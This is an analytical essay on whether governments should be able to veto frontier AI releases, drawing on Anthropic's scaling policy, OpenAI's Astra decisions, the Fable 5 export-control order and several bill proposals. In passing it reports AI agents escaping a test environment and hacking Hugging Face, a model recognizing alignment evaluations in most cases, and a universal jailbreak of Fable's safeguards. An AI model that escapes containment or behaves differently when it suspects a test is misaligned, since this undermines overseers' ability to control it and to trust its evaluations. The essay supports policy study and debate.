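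*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. In response to the post, a commenter on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. It hardly matters to FLI's argument whether Anthropic broke a firm promise or never made one.

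Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as protection against the best state-backed hackers. The second and third reasons support FLI's view that companies need a common rule. The first would also be a problem for a regulator, because government testers would have to rely on the same immature science.

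Anthropic also said the earlier policy had pushed it to build better filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, which it put in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. So voluntary commitments changed behavior while they were affordable. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise when it expected the next safeguards to cost far more, as one would expect from FLI's second premise.

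The evidence on the other three companies is weaker. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release if it admits this publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's. But that version of the framework dates from April 2025, before two earlier editions of the index, so this allowance is not a new retreat. FLI cites a reviewer's judgment that Google DeepMind and Meta had backed away from their pledges, but does not quote the wording that changed.

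Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, goes further, writing for FLI's index page that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does not support a claim that strong. The company has withdrawn an unconditional promise to wait, but it still commits to publishing its reasons for thinking a model's benefits justify its risks.

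### The White House and Seoul promises

Companies have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study that FLI did not produce, scored 16 companies on 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

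These scores probably understate compliance. The researchers counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require publication. A company might guard its weights well but choose not to explain how. The AI Safety Index has the same weakness, so although the study is independent of FLI's opinions, it relies on much the same kind of evidence. The study does show that the public often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

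At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Mistral signed but still had no published framework two years later. Anthropic also signed, but its current policy no longer contains an unconditional promise not to develop or deploy such models. No government could penalize either company for breaking the Seoul commitments.

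### When companies held back

Companies have nevertheless held back powerful models in 2026 without a legal order. In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software flaws and could write working attacks on some of them for under $50 a run. Supporters of self-regulation can reasonably point out that the company recognized a danger and acted before any regulator did.

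FLI regards this as little better than luck. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement published on May 5, Hardin (2026) wrote that Anthropic "simply chose not to release it broadly. But it could have." Aguirre added that no single company should have that discretion. They are right that no law would have stopped a broad release in April. But luck may be the wrong word, because Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful. A company whose model helped criminals attack banks would face lawsuits and lose customers. One case cannot show how reliably those reasons would restrain a company.

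OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. It said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the highest cyberattack danger level in its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Seetharaman reported on September 1 that OpenAI had also paused much of its model development for two weeks after other AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

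On September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, and released it with stronger protections. A limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only trusted testers could use Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities. OpenAI may well have judged the risk correctly, but the same company measured the danger, chose the safeguards, decided that they were good enough and stood to profit from the release.

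Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is the strongest of the three cases against FLI, because OpenAI shelved a planned product because of its own test results.

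However, the two OpenAI decisions were not purely voluntary. SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its own published framework, and the federal government was reviewing new models by then. Rules much weaker than a veto may therefore explain some of OpenAI's caution.

By FLI's reasoning, voluntary restraint will fail when holding back would mean letting a less careful rival overtake the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly faced that choice. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it had just released GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a very capable new model to sell. Anthropic could offer Mythos to selected organizations while keeping it from the public.

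## Objections to a government veto and the replies

Even if competition sometimes leads companies to release models they should hold back, as FLI argues, officials might not choose better. Opponents of a veto expect officials to block useful models, lack tests that reveal dangerous ones, punish companies they dislike, or check models too late.

### Innovation and incumbents

The Trump administration's main objection is that overseeing all new models would be overreach, with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The White House gave this as its reason for not doing so when it announced its voluntary review in June 2026, O'Brien reported. But FLI wants a veto only over the most powerful models, and the administration forced two of those out of use ten days after that announcement.

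David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects to the motives of companies that ask for regulation. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic is pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for example by backing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

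In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing who may build powerful models becomes harder to enforce as the cost of building them falls. They argue that licensing also concentrates AI in a few companies, so one company's flaws can affect everyone at once. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by better defending the computer systems that attackers target.

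FLI sells no AI models, so Sacks's charge about motive does not apply to it. The effect on competition depends largely on the law's threshold. FLI's 2024 limits would have covered some models small enough to run on a home computer. A rule like the one in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would burden Anthropic but not most startups, because it would exempt companies with no more than $500 million in AI revenue unless they spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

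Delay would be costly even for a large company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the company's proposal, that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Much of that time is spent on clinical trials, which an AI model would not need. But developers replace frontier models within months, so even a six-month review would use up much of a model's commercial life.

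Tegmark answers that too little regulation can hurt an industry more than strict regulation. He told the Senate forum in 2023 that better oversight could probably have prevented the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his account, the accident turned the public against nuclear power and prompted rules that made new plants too expensive. The United States then authorized no new ones for over 30 years. He wants regulation to protect AI from a similar disaster.

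The history does not fit this argument well. US utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and they later canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. The decline began before the accident, which probably deepened and prolonged it.

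A federal license did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Tegmark himself points out that engineers at the company that supplied the defective equipment had spotted the problem earlier but failed to notify customers. Their failure is a stronger argument for mandatory incident reporting than for a veto. His examples of aviation and medicine support FLI's case better, because both industries have prospered under regulators that can keep a product off the market.

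### Whether anyone can show that a model is safe

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) supports mandatory review but concedes that AI models are harder to test than drugs, because a drug is a single compound with a known formula, while a model's behavior changes with further training, how people use it and the other systems it connects to. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise further problems in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The product that needs approval is hard to define, many of the possible harms are too uncertain to estimate, and several companies may share responsibility for one system.

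Even a perfect test result leaves considerable doubt. If testers try 3,000 times to get around a model's safeguards and fail every time, a standard statistical rule implies that the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if criminals made a million attempts, about a thousand might succeed. The real number could be higher, since attackers learn from their failures and share methods that work.

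Models can also recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

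FLI replies that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. Whether this amounts to a ban depends on what counts as proof, and Tegmark used two standards in the same Senate statement. He asked developers to show that a system posed no "undue risk" and that its benefits outweighed its harms. He also said the best systems would be "provably safe and controllable".

The FDA applies something like the lower standard. It approves drugs with known side effects after limited trials, and some later turn out to be too dangerous to sell. An AI developer with good but imperfect safeguards could pass a similar test. No developer can currently prove a general-purpose model safe in the stricter sense, so a regulator that demanded such proof would be banning frontier releases. FLI accepts that outcome for superintelligence. For other models, it would have to say how much risk is "undue", and its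 proposals do not give a figure.

When tests are inconclusive, the public may lose a useful model under FLI's rule or, without a veto, suffer a harm that nobody can reverse. FLI's rule makes more sense for dangers such as an engineered pandemic, where one mistake could kill a great many people, than for harms that a company could correct after release.

Just Security argues that cybersecurity is a good place to begin because testers can check objectively whether a model has found and exploited a software flaw. That works for measuring a model's abilities, but judging whether safeguards will keep criminals from using those abilities is much harder. The effectiveness of safeguards was the point in dispute when the US government first forced a model out of use.

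### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Fable was about as capable as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, but had safeguards to stop users from accessing its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, to a small number of trusted organizations.

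On the day of the release, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute announced that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, a way around all of a model's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as saying that the first version took a few hours. Two more days of testing extended it to some multi-step attacks, so the team must have had access to Fable before the public did.

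The US government seems to have acted on a separate report from Amazon, whose researchers had also found a way around the safeguards. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Sacks said the White House then asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

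Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the same method would work on rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group of security researchers, agrees that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The group added that the shutdown took a valuable tool from the people who repair software.

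But the government's concern had some basis. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public without safeguards. If users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, they would have access to much the same dangerous abilities.

The order's legal basis was weaker, and the government neither published the order nor explained it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI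 Models* (2026) adds that the order stretched rules about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

Anthropic got no hearing before it had to comply. Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" without due process. Anthropic's technical staff met officials the following week, and four House members from both parties wrote to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what risk had justified the order, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic then gradually restored Fable and, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), got clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organizations.

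Critics had predicted something like this, including Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who told O'Brien on June 2 that officials might "weaponize" the new review process against companies such as Anthropic. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California found that this was retaliation rather than a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, MeriTalk reports.

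This does not prove that the Fable order was also retaliation. A different department issued it after a warning from an outside company, and withdrew it within three weeks. But because the government kept its reasons secret, nobody outside the government could rule out retaliation.

FLI can also cite the episode in its favor. British testers had found a serious weakness before the release, when fixing it would have disrupted no customers, yet no US law required Anthropic to wait. The government improvised after people had come to depend on the model. According to the British MP Tom Tugendhat, hospitals and companies in Britain lost access overnight. Under a law with public standards, the argument could have happened before the release, and GPT-5.5 could have faced the same test.

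However, a statute would prevent abuse only if it required written reasons, equal treatment of competitors and a quick appeal to a court. Neither FLI's 2023 proposals nor its summary of the new Act includes a right of appeal. Until FLI adds these protections, a company in Anthropic's position has good reason to fear the proposed veto.

### Release as the checkpoint

Another objection is that a veto over releases comes too late, because a company's staff can use a model before customers do, including to build its successor. A model could escape its developer's control or speed up dangerous research without ever being released. Anthropic has begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. In November 2026 it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

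FLI largely agrees, and has also asked for checks before training and internal deployment. The objection therefore applies to a law that covers only releases, not to FLI's wider proposal. But the wider proposal would let officials supervise a company's internal research as well as its products, which would give a hostile administration more opportunities to interfere.

Foreign models are a harder problem for a veto. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the United States blocked a model because of its hacking abilities, a comparable one might be available to download within about half a year.

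The block might also push customers toward foreign suppliers. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses. He added that no other country is close to the United States in building data centers or producing chips, so customers could not replace everything they get from the United States.

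Tegmark answered in 2023 that winning a race to uncontrollable AI would still put American society at risk. That is a reasonable argument against building superintelligence first, but it would not prevent others from building it. Aguirre's scheme relies on an international agreement to prevent that.

A delay of half a year would still help against cyberattacks, because software companies could use the blocked model privately to find and repair flaws before attackers got an equivalent. A delay would help much less against a danger with no ready defense, such as a model that nobody can control. In that case, a national veto would mostly give the government time to negotiate with other countries.

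### Supporters of a narrower veto

Anthropic objected to the Fable order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's June proposal, published two days before the order, would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and cover catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and from automated AI research that could make these risks worse. Amodei asked for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

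In October, Politico published a considerably weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

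Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend a model, for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

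Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that mistakes with frontier models may be permanent, so the government should take a model down first and argue in court afterward.

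Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, it would not have protected Anthropic from the Fable order, because the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter and avoided the court.

By late November, Amodei (2026) was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control over how fast frontier AI advances. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the government could block internal training as well as releases. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only with matching gains in safety and security.

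| Proposal | Trigger for a block | Standard of proof | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2023 | The developer has not won approval | Developer shows no undue risk and a net benefit | Harm to individuals or society; audit before training, approval before release |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | Government finds the risk unacceptable in light of an outside assessment | Four catastrophic risks; deployment of large developers' models |
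| Draft bill, October 2026 | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Commerce Department convinces a court that owes it no deference | Three sources of harm; release or use |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Testing or a capability threshold leads to a block | Safety and security have kept pace with capability | Frontier companies; training, internal use and release |

In the Fable case, FLI's rule would have required Anthropic to explain before June 9 why the British jailbreak did not make the release too risky, and Fable would have stayed off the market until Anthropic succeeded. Under the October draft, Anthropic could have released the model on schedule. The Commerce Department would then have needed to convince a judge that a disputed jailbreak put more than 50 people in imminent danger or threatened over $1 billion in damage, and it would probably have lost.

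Amodei's November outline is closer to FLI's position than the October draft, because under it a model could fail simply for lacking adequate safety gains. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and he believes companies can build powerful AI safely. FLI wants a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Amodei wrote in June that "perhaps relatively soon" the most powerful systems might resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than he was proposing.
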